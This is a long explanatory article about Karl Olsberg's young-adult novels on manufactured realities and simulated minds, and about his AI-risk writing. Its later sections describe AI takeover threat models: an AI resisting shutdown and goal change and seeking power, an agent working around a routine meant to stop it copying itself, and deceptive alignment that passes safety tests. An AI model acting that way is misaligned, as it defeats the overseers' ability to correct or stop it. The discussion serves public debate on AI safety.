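# Karl Olsberg's Girl in a Strange Land and simulated digital minds

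## What is Girl in a Strange Land, and what happens in it?

*Girl in a Strange Land* is a science-fiction thriller for young adults by the German author Karl Olsberg, written in German despite its English title. Loewe Verlag, of Bindlach, Bavaria, published it on 9 October 2018 as a 336-page paperback for readers aged 14 and over. Its heroine, Sophia, grows up in a closed religious community in the Alps and believes that war rages across the rest of the world. When she leaves, she finds a highly advanced society instead.

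The novel came out almost exactly a year after Loewe Verlag's *Boy in a White Room* (2017). A third novel, *Boy in a Dead End*, has a similar title. Loewe Verlag lists it on an English rights sheet among Olsberg's further books, without a date or series number. Galaxus' shop listing for *Girl in a Strange Land* (2018) has the October release date but gives the length as 288 pages, which is probably a mistake, since Loewe gives that length for the first novel.

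Loewe Verlag calls *Girl in a Strange Land* (2018) a *Fortsetzung*, or sequel, in its German description, but a "standalone thriller" on its English rights page, which is for foreign publishers who might buy a translation. Both labels can fit if the book shares themes with its predecessor, *Boy in a White Room*, more than a continuing plot. Loewe's summaries suggest this, since they introduce a new heroine in a new setting and mention nobody from the earlier story. *Boy in a White Room* is about Manuel, who wakes without memories in a sealed white room and can reach the outside world only through a computer-generated voice called Alice.

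Karl Olsberg is the pen name of Karl-Ludwig von Wendt. He completed a doctorate on early applications of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Münster in 1988, as the literature scholar Ulf Abraham notes in *KI in einigen Genres der Gegenwartsliteratur* (2026). He has worked as a management consultant and as a manager at a television station, and has founded several start-ups. His first novel, *Das System* (2007), reached the bestseller list of the magazine *Der Spiegel*. He has since written for adults, teenagers and children, and publishes essays on the risks of AI, many under his real name.

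Three terms are useful for discussing both novels. A virtual world is a computer-generated environment that someone perceives and acts in as if it were a place. A simulated mind is a mind that runs as a computer program, whether it was copied from a person or built from scratch. Either can exist without the other, since a player wearing a headset enters a virtual world with an ordinary brain, and a simulated mind could in principle steer a robot through a real street. A manufactured reality is a digital or physical setting that others arrange so that the person inside holds false beliefs about the world. The people who run a village could create one without a computer by controlling what the villagers hear. A computer game is a virtual world but not a manufactured reality, as long as the players know they are playing.

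### Sophia's story

Sophia lives in the Valley of the Awakened (*Tal der Erweckten*), a remote Alpine valley whose people have closed it off from the outside world. The name sounds religious in German, where *Erweckung* also means a religious revival. Sophia believes that a merciless war is raging everywhere else on earth and that people can still live in safety and peace only in the valley. This belief explains the valley's isolation and frightens off anyone who might want to check whether it is true.

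Then Mirko disappears. Loewe's German summary calls him Sophia's *Freund*, which can mean a friend or a boyfriend. The English summary is more exact, describing him as rebellious and Sophia as in love with him. His disappearance makes her question her strictly religious community, and she leaves the valley to look for him. She makes her discovery about the world on the way.

Outside, Sophia finds a technologically advanced society that seems perfect instead of a battlefield, and she has to ask whether her life so far has been one great lie, and if so, why. Loewe Verlag calls the society *scheinbar* perfect, a German word that in careful usage implies the appearance is deceptive. Loewe also quotes Helmuth Santler's review in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which says that Olsberg lets two different worlds collide and brings out their "frightening similarities". This suggests more strongly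 that Sophia has not simply exchanged a false world for a true one.

Loewe advertises AI as a "highly relevant topic" of the novel, but its summaries and the reviews it quotes leave out who or what runs the outside society, what AI does there, and why the valley exists. They also leave out whether any person or place in the story is simulated, whether Manuel returns, and how the book ends.

Readers who know dystopian fiction will be suspicious of the society that Sophia finds. Abraham, who surveys recent fiction about AI for use in schools, describes dystopias since Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) and George Orwell's *1984* (1949) as warnings against surveillance and arbitrary power over citizens who have lost their say. One of his examples is Neal Shusterman's trilogy *Scythe* (2016–2019), in which a bodiless AI called the Thunderhead makes nearly every important decision and people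 have grown comfortable under it. Sophia's new society would fit this pattern, but that doesn't show that Olsberg followed it, since an author who knows the genre's conventions can also depart from them.

### Deception by people and deception by computers

Sophia tests what she has heard by going to look for herself. If the teaching is that war is everywhere and peace exists only in the valley, a single peaceful place elsewhere refutes it, so she does not have to survey the world or find out who first told the story.

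Sophia's discovery shows that the teaching is false now, but not that it was always false or that anyone lied. A war can end without the news reaching a closed valley, and parents and preachers can sincerely pass on an error for generations after the last person who knew better has died. The valley is a manufactured reality only if somebody arranged it to mislead the people inside, and Loewe only asks its readers whether there was a lie. Sophia also doesn't yet know whether her new guides are right about the society she has just entered, only that her old ones were wrong.

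A community deceives mainly through what its members tell one another. If the valley is the physical place it appears to be, Sophia perceives it correctly and is wrong only about what she cannot see. To keep her mistaken, people must constantly repeat the story, discourage travel and explain away whatever does not fit, and any of them may fail or refuse. A rebellious boy is a risk to the deception, and so is his absence, because somebody who misses him will ask where he went.

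A computer that generates an entire virtual world controls everything a person in it can observe. Travelling to the next valley would prove nothing, because the same program produces that valley too. Manuel's position in the earlier novel is much closer to this. The lesson outline *Boy in a white room*, from a Baden-Württemberg school website, describes the cube in which he wakes. The walls seem to glow by themselves, he finds no door or window, and he can no longer feel touch. He can search the internet for contradictions, but the results reach him through Alice, and he cannot step outside to compare them with anything. A simulated mind would have even more difficulty, because whoever runs the program could in principle alter its memories as well as its surroundings, whereas a village elder can only try to persuade.

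The two kinds of deception can also occur together. In a literary agency's summary of *Boy in a White Room*, Manuel learns that his body lies badly injured in a hospital and that only computer technology keeps his consciousness alive. He must then decide whether to trust a man who claims to be his father. Like Sophia, he depends on what others tell him, but he cannot go to the hospital to check. Sophia may also face some of Manuel's problem, since Loewe Verlag presents her novel to foreign publishers under the heading "Virtuality or Reality?". If Olsberg means that question literally, Sophia cannot answer it by leaving the valley, because the world beyond could be just as artificial.

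Loewe names reality and self-determination as the novel's philosophical subjects, and Sophia's situation connects them. As long as she believes there is war beyond the mountains, nobody has to lock her in, because she stays to be safe. But if somebody planted that belief to keep her there, that person has in effect made the decision for her, and she cannot object until she learns that she had an alternative. An honest mistake would limit her choices just as much, though she would have nobody to accuse of planning it.

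### Reception and translations

The documented reception consists largely of quotations the publisher selected, so it is favorable, as expected. Besides Santler, Loewe Verlag quotes Stiftung Lesen, a German foundation that promotes reading, which recommends the book as an exciting story that can make teenagers and adults think. The blog gedanken-vielfalt.de praises the book as a dark but realistic dystopia that might even come true in the near future. Santler's comment is the most useful of the three because it covers how Olsberg built the novel as well as how exciting it is.

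*Boy in a White Room* was nominated for the German Youth Literature Prize in 2018. Loewe uses that nomination to advertise the sequel, *Girl in a Strange Land*, for which it names no prize. Loewe has sold translation rights to the first novel in Czech, simplified Chinese, English, Korean, Lithuanian, Romanian and Turkish, but for the sequel it lists only a Lithuanian sale and none in English. Although the sequel is described as "standalone", its only listed translation sale is in a language for which Loewe has also sold the first novel.

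Academic attention has also gone to other books. Abraham set out to examine works since 2018 in which AI plays a key role. From Olsberg's books he chose *Infernia* (2023), a later novel about a computer game whose characters may be able to suffer. He notes that it was not Olsberg's first novel about AI for young readers but does not discuss *Girl in a Strange Land*.

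## What does Boy in a White Room say about being a simulated mind?

Manuel, the fifteen-year-old narrator of Karl Olsberg's *Boy in a White Room*, goes through several false accounts of who and where he is before learning, in the last forty pages, that he is a simulated mind, specifically a brain scan copy. To make such a copy, researchers would record the structure of one person's brain and run a computer model of it. Like a saved file, the recording does nothing by itself, but anyone who has it can start the model as often as they like.

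Olsberg took his epigraph from *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) by the French philosopher René Descartes. In it, a powerful and deceitful demon is supposed to have invented the sky, the earth, every color and sound, and even Descartes's own hands and eyes. Descartes asks whether any belief could survive this deception. Manuel is in this position from the first page, with researchers and their computers in the demon's place.

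### The layers of reality

Manuel wakes in the white room with no memories of his own life, though he still knows what a tree, a dog and a computer are. The computer voice Alice tells him that the room is a simulation, so he suspects drugs and a very good virtual-reality headset. If this is a game, he reasons, his task is to get out. Alice can open webcams for him, and a picture from a Dutch zoo is time-stamped 27 April 2017. In the English edition (2021), translated by Larisa Villar Hauser, he reflects that at least he knows the date, but he is wrong by forty years. He drops the idea of a game when he finds a newspaper report about a deadly break-in at the home of Henning Jaspers, an internet entrepreneur in Hamburg. When he asks who Jaspers is, Alice says that Jaspers is his father.

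The fullest account of what happens next is in Kanov's (2026) University of Vienna master's thesis, *Zwischen Weltentwurf und Selbstentwurf*. (Kanov calls the father "Jasper Hennings", a billionaire, but in the novel's first chapter he is Henning Jaspers, a millionaire.) Jaspers appears as an avatar, a computer-generated figure that represents a person. He blames Manuel's injuries on kidnappers, who also killed his mother, and says that electrodes in Manuel's brain now connect him to the virtual world. He shows Manuel the unconscious body in the hospital, then a copy of his old bedroom, which brings back no memories. Manuel steers a drone to the cemetery and sees a woman in white whom nobody else can see. On a video service he finds a girl called Julia, who seems familiar. He learns that she is his sister, but Jaspers says Manuel has no sister, and Manuel has to choose whom to believe.

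Jaspers would rather have Manuel live in Middle-earth, the setting of J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which his programmers have rebuilt for him. There Manuel can fly on a giant eagle and become a hero or a king. He knows this world is artificial, and at first he returns to the white room because he wants to be as close to reality as possible. Later he gives in, fights orcs as an elf and even welcomes a wound because it makes the place feel more real. He believes software controls the characters he meets until he discovers that one of them, Alandil, is a woman acting on Jaspers's instructions. This reverses the usual worry that an AI will pass for a human. Manuel loses his trust in the adults and falls back on Descartes's conclusion that he must at least exist, since he is thinking.

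Marten Raffay, Jaspers's former business partner, seems to offer help. He sends Manuel a coded message built from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The code, as the Baden-Württemberg lesson outline notes, is "Cogito, ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am"). It opens a hidden virtual room, where Marten and Julia tell Manuel that Jaspers is not his father and is using him for experiments in separating mind from body to overcome death. While Manuel operates the villa's technical systems from inside, they break in and disconnect his body from the machines. He wakes to pain and harsh light and takes this for the real world. But Marten and his wife Gisa put him in their dead son's bedroom, weaken him with medication and keep him there as a replacement. The woman in white appears again. Manuel finally gets out with a changed formula, "Ego Manuel sum" ("I am Manuel"), and is back in the white room.

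Eva Hausmann, whom Manuel knows as a psychologist working for Jaspers, is waiting for him there and tells him it is 13 August 2057. Julia is with her and turns out to be the woman in white. Manuel now has an artificial body. Eva tells him that researchers once scanned his brain, and in Kanov's account she describes the scan as the moment "we killed you". They built a model from the scan, tested it repeatedly in simulated worlds, and shut down the versions that failed. One of the tests was the choice between comfortable Middle-earth and the bleak white room.

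By then the experiment has become a mission, because people have lost control of several AIs. A reading sheet for pupils, Fachredaktion Deutsch's *Lesezettel „Boy in a white room“*, mentions a war between the systems and the rise of seven "Titans". Eva hopes Manuel can act as an envoy because he understands both humans and machines, but he feels betrayed.

According to the same sheet, the original boy died in 2032 of an incurable nerve disease. Olsberg returned to him in a prequel, *Boy in a Dead End* (2019). Loewe Verlag's page on the book identifies the disease as ALS, which has completely paralyzed him. He must decide whether to accept a scan that will destroy his brain. The dates conflict, because the New Books in German review places the prequel in 2034, two years after the boy's death according to the pupils' sheet.

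Manuel talks to an earlier version of his own software and learns that the woman in white was a deliberate disturbance, meant to make him think critically. The earlier version also calls human beings an *Auslaufmodell*, a product line about to be discontinued. Eva then asks her last question, whether Manuel is human. He reasons, "I think, therefore I am. I am, therefore I decide", and answers yes.

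Accounts of what follows differ. In the lesson outline, Manuel's answer leads to his death. They switch him off if he says he is human, and he lives on as an AI if he says he is not. Kanov writes only that the answer might lead to a shutdown, and that Manuel then apparently wakes in the white room again, disoriented. The pupils' sheet includes the question "Does Manuel die?", and a review from the Bavarian teachers' association BLLV calls the outcome open, which is probably the safest description. Even if a boy wakes in the white room, he could be the Manuel who spoke to Eva, with his memory wiped, or a new copy who has never met her. Manuel also can't rule out that 2057 is one more test. Eva's story explains the woman in white and his missing memories, but he has already believed other stories that explained a lot.

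### What "I think, therefore I am" proves

Manuel starts with a good argument that he exists. Even a demon who deceived him about everything would need somebody to deceive, so he cannot be wrong about existing while he is thinking. The argument works as well for a simulated mind as for a boy in a hospital bed, provided the simulated mind really thinks.

Eva cannot use the argument "I think, therefore I am" on Manuel's behalf, because she only hears his words, and a very simple program could print that sentence without thinking. The lesson outline connects her chapters with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation alone whether a partner is a human or a computer. A machine that passes can talk like a person, but philosophers still dispute whether that is enough for thought. In *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes argued that no machine could respond sensibly to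 whatever people say to it, and he took this as a sign that machines lack reason. Readers don't share Eva's difficulty, because Manuel narrates the book and they follow his thoughts directly.

But "I exist" doesn't imply "I am human". An essay in Commonweal explains that Descartes concludes he is fundamentally a thinking thing, not a human being, because he knows that he thinks before he knows that he has eyes or arms. If anything, Descartes's argument gives Manuel a reason to set aside the question of whether he is human.

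Manuel decides that he is human, but whether he can settle the question by deciding depends on what "human" means. If it means belonging to a biological species, his artificial body counts against him whatever he decides. If it means thinking and feeling as people do, he has a good claim, but it comes from the scan rather than his choice. He can, however, decide whose values he wants to live by and whose side he will take. Eva asks what he is, but those decisions may be what she most needs to know about an envoy.

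The argument also cannot show that Manuel is the boy whose brain the researchers scanned. Descartes is certain of his existence only while he is thinking, and that certainty doesn't extend to who he was years ago. Kanov notes that Manuel himself doubts he is still that boy, because his body is different and he lacks personal memories.

### One boy, one scan, two running versions

A simpler case than the novel's helps explain what a shutdown would be. Suppose researchers scan a boy's brain and the scan kills him. They start two versions, A and B, from the recording, and both wake up remembering the boy's childhood. A and B spend a week in separate rooms. Then the researchers erase A and leave B running. Did anybody die when A was erased?

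Philosophers treat this as a problem of numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. For example, two copies of a book can contain exactly the same text and still be two separate books.

**Memory.** In a chapter on identity added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), John Locke distinguishes a "man", a living human body, from a "person", a thinking being that can consider itself the same being at different times. For Locke, a person extends as far back as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions, which later philosophers usually interpret as memory. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler.

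By this standard, A and B are each the same person as the boy, so they must also be the same person as each other. But they are not, since neither remembers the other's week. Locke allows that two streams of consciousness with no access to each other would be two persons, even in one body. If A is a separate person by the end of the week, erasing it is a death, even though someone who remembers the boy's childhood lives on. If the researchers instead saved A and later restarted it with its memories, A would continue as people do after a dreamless sleep.

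Manuel remembers hardly anything of the boy's life, so if identity depends strictly on memory, he is a new person. On that view, the failed versions were also separate people, and each erasure ended one of them.

In "Personal Identity and Individuation" (1957), Bernard Williams argues that being the same person requires having the same body. He imagines a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes. If this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They can't both be Fawkes, so Williams concludes that matching memories are not enough.

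On this view the boy died in the scanner, and A and B are only like him. When Eva says "we killed you", she is right that someone was killed but wrong that it was the mind she is talking to. Erasing A cannot kill the boy again, but it is less clear whether it kills anyone else. Eric Olson, in *The Human Animal* (1997), argues that each of us is a living organism and lasts as long as that organism does. If only organisms can die, erasing A kills no one, though it could still be a serious wrong if A had plans and wanted to go on. Counting the computer as A's body would create a problem if A and B ran on the same computer. They would then share a body, and it would be hard to explain on the bodily view why they are two persons.

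**Psychological continuity.** In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected to Locke with the case of an old general. The general remembers his deeds as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged at school, but the general has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general both is and is not the schoolboy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit answers by counting overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits, which link the general to the boy through the officer. Identity also requires that the chain doesn't branch. On the broadest version of the view, the continuity can have any cause, including a scan.

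If the researchers had started only A, A would be the boy. Because they also started B, neither A nor B is the boy. It seems absurd that the boy's survival should depend on what happens in another room, and Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is continuity, not identity. The boy has that continuity with both A and B.

Erasing A still ends a person, since A and B have separate lives from the moment they start. The loss is greater the more they have diverged. After a minute, B still has almost everything A would lose, but after many years, B's survival would be little comfort to A. Parfit discusses a traveler who learns that he will soon die on Earth while his replica lives on Mars. He argues that this is about as good as ordinary survival, but admits this is hard to believe.

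On both the memory and continuity views, erasing A is therefore the end of somebody. Only the view that ties death to organisms implies that the erasure is not a death, and it does so by restricting the word, without showing that nothing of value is lost. For judging Eva's tests, whether Manuel is the original boy matters less than whether each version had experiences and a future it wanted.

Whether Manuel consented depends on who he is. According to the BLLV review, the dying teenager agreed to become a link between the biological and digital worlds. If Manuel is that teenager, he agreed to the project, though not necessarily to every deception and shutdown that followed. If he is someone else, nobody asked for his consent.

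### A story about growing up

Kanov uses identity in a different sense, to mean the picture that young people form of who they are. She compares Manuel with the heroes of two other German-language novels for teenagers, Ursula Poznanski's *Cryptos* and Nina Scheweling's *Full Dive*. She reads all three heroes as going on a journey of initiation, in which a young person leaves childhood, passes through trials and comes out changed. Adolescents need time and freedom to try things out, and Manuel gets very little of either. Adults accompany him even in Middle-earth, and he has hardly any contact with people his own age. After the apparent rescue, Gisa lifts him out of the car like a baby and puts him in a child's bedroom. When he tells Eva that he is human, he defines himself for once, even though he risks being shut down.

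This explains why the answer can work as an ending although it fails as a proof. People partly make their self-image true by choosing it, as when a teenager decides to become a musician and starts practicing. But nobody can become the survivor of a brain scan by choosing to be one. Kanov herself finds that Manuel does not reach a stable identity. She also treats him as a representative of a new generation replacing the old one, in this case posthumans replacing humans. But she mostly analyzes his worlds as he sees them before the deception comes out, and she assumes that all the heroes she studies have a physical body outside the virtual world. That assumption fits the injured son in Jaspers's story better than the brain scan copy of 2057, so her thesis is less useful for understanding simulated minds than for understanding teenagers.

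### Critics, prize and schools

American reviewers liked the novel's questions more than its ending. Kirkus Reviews (2022) praised the "carefully crafted, thought-provoking questions about identity, self, and humanity" but found the borrowings from Tolkien and Lewis Carroll heavy-handed and the ending rushed. Publishers Weekly admired the twists but thought the very fast conclusion left questions unanswered. The page numbers on the pupils' sheet support the complaint about the rushed ending. Manuel's return to the white room begins on page 243 of 282, which leaves about a seventh of the book for the scan, the failed versions, the war of the AIs and the question of whether Manuel is human.

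The novel was nominated for the German Youth Literature Prize in the youth-book category, according to a literary agency's notice, *German National Award for Children and Juvenile Literature 2018* (2018). Six books compete in each of the critics' categories, and that year's prize received 580 submissions in total, according to *Deutscher Jugendliteraturpreis Nominierungen 2018* (2018), from the organizer, the Arbeitskreis für Jugendliteratur.

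Teachers can use *Boy in a White Room* to introduce philosophy as well as fiction. The lesson outline recommends it for school years 8 to 11, but later advises waiting until year 9 because younger pupils would not follow the connections. It plans at least twelve lessons, possibly shared with ethics or religious education. Pupils research and criticize the Turing test, discuss how mind and body relate, and debate whether doctors should keep people alive artificially. In the final unit, they apply Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to Manuel's choice between living on as an AI and dying as a human.

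## How does the novel connect with Olsberg's writing on AI risk?

*Girl in a Strange Land* is one of the novels about AI that Karl Olsberg has written since 2007. Several years after this novel, he explained in essays and interviews, mostly under his real name, Karl von Wendt, how a real AI could escape human control. These are good evidence of his later beliefs, but much weaker evidence of what he had in mind when he invented Sophia.

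### From Das System to AI Safety Camp

Olsberg's first novel, *Das System* (2007), was already about an AI that gets out of control. He knew the technology of the time from his doctorate, but in January 2023 he admitted that when he wrote the novel he had "no idea how an AI could really get out of control", and he called the book highly speculative.

The two young-adult novels followed in 2017 and 2018. *Boy in a White Room*, which features AIs that have escaped control, shows that Olsberg was still interested in the subject. There is less evidence for *Girl in a Strange Land*. Its publisher, Loewe Verlag, advertises AI as one of its topics, but that doesn't show how likely Olsberg thought a disaster was or what he thought would cause it. He may have known his later arguments by then or learned them afterwards.

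In 2022 von Wendt took part in AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work in teams on AI safety projects. He said afterwards that he now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most tasks at about human level, considerably sooner. He announced an English translation of his novel *VIRTUA* in January 2023 and then led a team at that year's camp. He also explains AI risks to Germans on a blog, KI-Risiken ("AI risks"), and in videos.

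### Why a capable AI could become uncontrollable

He set out his argument most fully in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview in which Heil and von Wendt discuss the subject for a German journal of technology assessment. He defines an uncontrollable AI as one that makes decisions automatically and can defeat or get around everything people do to correct or stop those decisions. Such an AI might be more intelligent than people, or it might have spread through computer networks like a virus so that nobody can remove it.

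An uncontrollable AI with a good goal might do no harm, but von Wendt worries that nobody knows how to give it one. This is the problem of AI alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend. Any wording of a goal may leave loopholes or room for misunderstanding. He compares this with Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods.

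The argument starts with the example of hiring a builder. The client has to explain exactly what he wants, the builder may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and the client can't easily check the work because some defects appear only years later. Economists call these principal-agent problems. Von Wendt thinks they are all worse with AI, because people understand AI less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court.

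Suppose that an AI has a goal and can make plans using a detailed model of the world that includes itself. It can work out that it will not reach the goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. Staying switched on and keeping the same goal therefore become instrumental goals, which means they help it achieve almost any other goal. Power and influence become instrumental goals too. The AI's plans now conflict with people's wish to be able to correct it, even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power.

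If the AI wins that conflict, von Wendt expects the result to be terrible, because the state of the world that best fits its goal probably leaves no room for what people want, and often none for their survival. He cites a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that if people forget to mention something they care about, an AI may push it to an extreme. For example, computing power helps with nearly every goal, so an AI might cover the world with server farms and heat the climate rapidly. People could forbid that in advance, but they can't forbid dangers they haven't discovered yet. When industrialization began, nobody knew to watch the carbon dioxide in the air.

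Such an AI would not have to match people at everything. Von Wendt thinks that long-term planning combined with a superhuman ability to manipulate people or technical systems could be enough, even if the AI couldn't fry an egg. It could get people to do the physical work, as dictators do.

Olsberg would like companies to stop developing general AIs until people know how to control them, and to invest in specialized systems instead. His favorite is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and which he says will never develop instrumental goals. That seems right, because AlphaFold predicts shapes and doesn't pursue anything. Specialization alone wouldn't be enough, since a specialized program that trades shares or breaks into computers could also make plans. He therefore needs to distinguish systems that plan from systems that don't, and companies will find it hard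 to avoid building systems that plan, since planning is much of what makes an AI assistant useful.

In 2024, von Wendt could still say that systems such as GPT-4 did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long software tasks with little supervision. These agents come closer to the planning he had in mind, though their work doesn't show that they would resist being switched off. He forecast that the critical phase could begin before 2030.

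### LeCun, Mitchell and the optimists

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with dominance. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports his argument that the smartest humans are not the ones in charge. In a post quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he says that political, business and military leaders direct advisers who are often smarter than they are. He thinks humans evolved their tendency to dominate or submit, and AI did not. According to The Decoder, he believes AI will take its goals from people and can therefore be a super-intelligent collaborator without a drive to dominate.

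Von Wendt replies that dominance is usually a means to something else. Some people may have a drive to dominate, but he doubts that it explains much, since even animals mostly compete for rank to get mates or food. An AI without this drive could still seek power as a means to its goals, just as it would seek computing power.

This is a good answer to the point about evolution. LeCun's comparison with advisers is also weaker than it looks, because advisers depend on the leader for their jobs, live under the same laws and are only somewhat smarter. But LeCun can still say that the usefulness of power depends on the goal. An AI that has to book one flight and then stop gains almost nothing from controlling the world. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can reliably give an AI such limited goals. LeCun thinks they can, while von Wendt sees no solution in sight.

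At the Munk Debate on 22 June 2023, the two sides argued publicly over whether AI research poses an existential threat, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. By von Wendt's account, LeCun's main point was that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Von Wendt noticed that LeCun was thereby conceding the danger if somebody is stupid enough to do so.

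Mitchell argued that researchers in the 1960s wrongly expected human-level AI soon, and that talk of extinction draws energy away from real problems. Von Wendt called the historical argument a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works in stable times but misleads in unusual ones. He considered the point about real problems irrelevant to the question debated, which is fair, although it may matter a great deal for government spending. Another forum user objected that heuristics and arguments are both evidence, of different strengths, and that Tegmark had used a heuristic himself when he described how weapons grew deadlier over time. Von Wendt partly agreed, and also admitted that worry about his three adult sons might cloud his analysis.

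Somebody else suggested that an intelligent AI could figure out what people want. Von Wendt accepts that it probably could, but doubts it would care. He says people know fairly well what chickens, pigs and cows want and still treat them very badly.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a more technical case in their AI Optimism initiative. They find a takeover implausible and expect it to be easy to instill human values in AI, even if it comes to think too fast for people to supervise directly. Their view deserves to be taken seriously because developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network and repeat the same test thousands of times, which nobody can do with an employee or a child. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human values.

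Von Wendt's post can't refute Belrose and Pope, because he criticizes optimism as a general attitude and leaves these arguments to people he considers better qualified. He had already said in early 2023 that optimism is a bad strategy for existential risks and that anyone who builds AGI should have to show that it is safe. The stakes are a good reason to put the burden of proof on the builders, since nobody would be left to learn from a fatal mistake. It's less clear what would count as proof. He said he would like to see a proof from anybody who claims to have solved alignment, but engineers almost never prove that a complicated system will behave well in every situation, and he has no obvious way to say how much weaker evidence would be enough.

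### Do tests examine the model or a persona?

Von Wendt also questions the most obvious evidence for optimism, that AI systems behave well in tests. As he understands it, somebody who chats with Claude or ChatGPT is really talking to a fictional persona, which the underlying language model selects from a nearly infinite number of possible ones. A safety test may therefore examine only that persona, without showing what others the model can adopt.

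One commenter thought a superintelligent AI would make the situation worse, because testers couldn't even rely on examining a persona. Von Wendt agreed that it would be much worse, but suggested that a persona could be any "self-model" with its own principles, values and style, in which case even a superintelligence would use at least one. The natural way to look behind the persona would be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations, but von Wendt is skeptical of it.

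How much this matters depends on how stable the persona is. If developers can train a model to keep the same character in every situation it will meet, users can learn most of what they need to know from tests of that character. But if an unusual request or a new kind of task can bring out a different character, users can learn little about those cases from a good test result, and testers can't try everything.

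### Two failure stories

Von Wendt's team at the 2023 camp wrote stories about how people might lose control of AI. He said the team drew inspiration partly from films such as *WarGames* and *The Day After*, which he credits with changing Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war.

In *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, published on 6 June 2023 by von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, open-source developers build a self-improving AI agent and connect it to a network of other agents. They include a routine to stop it from copying itself, but the agent treats this as a bug and works around it. As people delete copies, the hardest to find survive and spread, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented that the most capable systems would probably come from the big companies. Von Wendt agreed. His team did not consider the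 scenario the most likely one, but had picked it because few people had described it in detail.

*A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)*, published two weeks later by the same team (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), has a more conventional scenario. In 2026, a company called MegaAI has a language model that beats experts on most intelligence tests, and it wants to sell the model as a personal assistant called Friendlyface. The safety team can't rule out deceptive alignment, in which an AI with a goal its developers didn't intend behaves well during training and testing so that nobody changes it. With rivals about to launch their own assistants, the managers release Friendlyface anyway. The paper lists its assumptions, including that language models can grow into AGI without a major obstacle and that governments do not regulate them effectively in time. It describes the story as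 an example, not a prediction.

Much of the premise looks familiar at the end of 2026. AI assistants are as popular as the team imagined, but several companies compete for their users, whereas MegaAI takes over the market. Researchers can still explain only parts of what their models compute. MegaAI's safety team would have the same trouble today, though this doesn't mean any real assistant is hiding a goal.

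### VIRTUA and the young-adult novels

*VIRTUA*, subtitled *KI – Kontrolle ist Illusion* ("AI – control is an illusion"), is a thriller about these worries. Daniel, a psychologist, takes a job at the Berlin branch of Mental Systems, which is racing other companies to build the first AGI. Its AI, Virtua, seems to be ahead. Then a hacker attack appears to destroy years of research, the head of the AI safety team disappears, and Daniel tries to find out why.

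Readers of *Boy in a White Room* follow Manuel, a machine mind, from the inside and learn of each deception when he does. In *VIRTUA* they mostly follow Daniel, who sees the machine, Virtua, from the outside and doesn't know whether to trust it. Manuel is mainly a victim of the researchers who deceive him, while Virtua manipulates people. Olsberg told Heil that he was most worried at the time about an AI that is in some ways more intelligent than people and gets out of control by manipulating them.

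The novels also differ in how people lose control. In the earlier novel, people have already lost it when Eva tells Manuel what happened. *VIRTUA* shows it happening, as competition leads the company to cut back on safety and people come to trust the machine. Steffen, Lee and Steffen (2025), in *Let's Talk AI*, compare the book to the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heated water because it never notices a sudden change.

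*Girl in a Strange Land* is harder to connect with Olsberg's writing on AI risk, because Loewe's summaries mention no machine mind, either as a victim or as a danger. Like Daniel, Sophia is a newcomer to an impressive, technologically advanced place and has reason to wonder what is behind its pleasant surface. But many thrillers begin this way, so the likeness is not evidence that Olsberg had *VIRTUA*'s argument in mind in 2018.

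Readers who discussed *VIRTUA* with Olsberg online liked its picture of a reckless race and its many references to AI safety research, but one found it not technical enough for people who already understand the technology and need convincing about alignment. In one subplot, Virtua, under the name Juna, chats with a man called Jerry before the company has released it. Several readers were puzzled that Virtua could reach him but couldn't copy itself onto the internet. Olsberg admitted that he hadn't thought the early contact through and that readers could regard it as a logical flaw. He had since thought of an explanation and planned to add it to a revised version.

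Another reader thought it unwise to let the most reasonable characters say that alignment is unsolvable. Olsberg answered that he had made the story pessimistic on purpose, as a warning, and that his characters' opinions aren't necessarily his own. He is deeply skeptical that anyone can make an uncontrollable AI provably beneficial, but doesn't call it impossible. He thinks that in the near future it would be much easier to avoid building such an AI than to solve alignment. When asked to add a note that the situation is less hopeless than the novel implies, he pointed to the epilogue, where he gives his own view. The reader's concern was still reasonable, because people who are convinced that a problem has no solution may not work on it.

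### The interview in the 2026 book

The latest-dated statement of his views is an interview, *Let's Talk AI with Science Fiction Author Karl von Wendt* (von Wendt and Steffen, 2026). According to the book's preface (AISoLA, *Preface*, 2025), Barbara Steffen recorded most of the interviews at an AI conference and a few online afterwards, and the interviewees then edited their transcripts. The preface was out by February 2025, so the interview took place before the AI advances of 2026.

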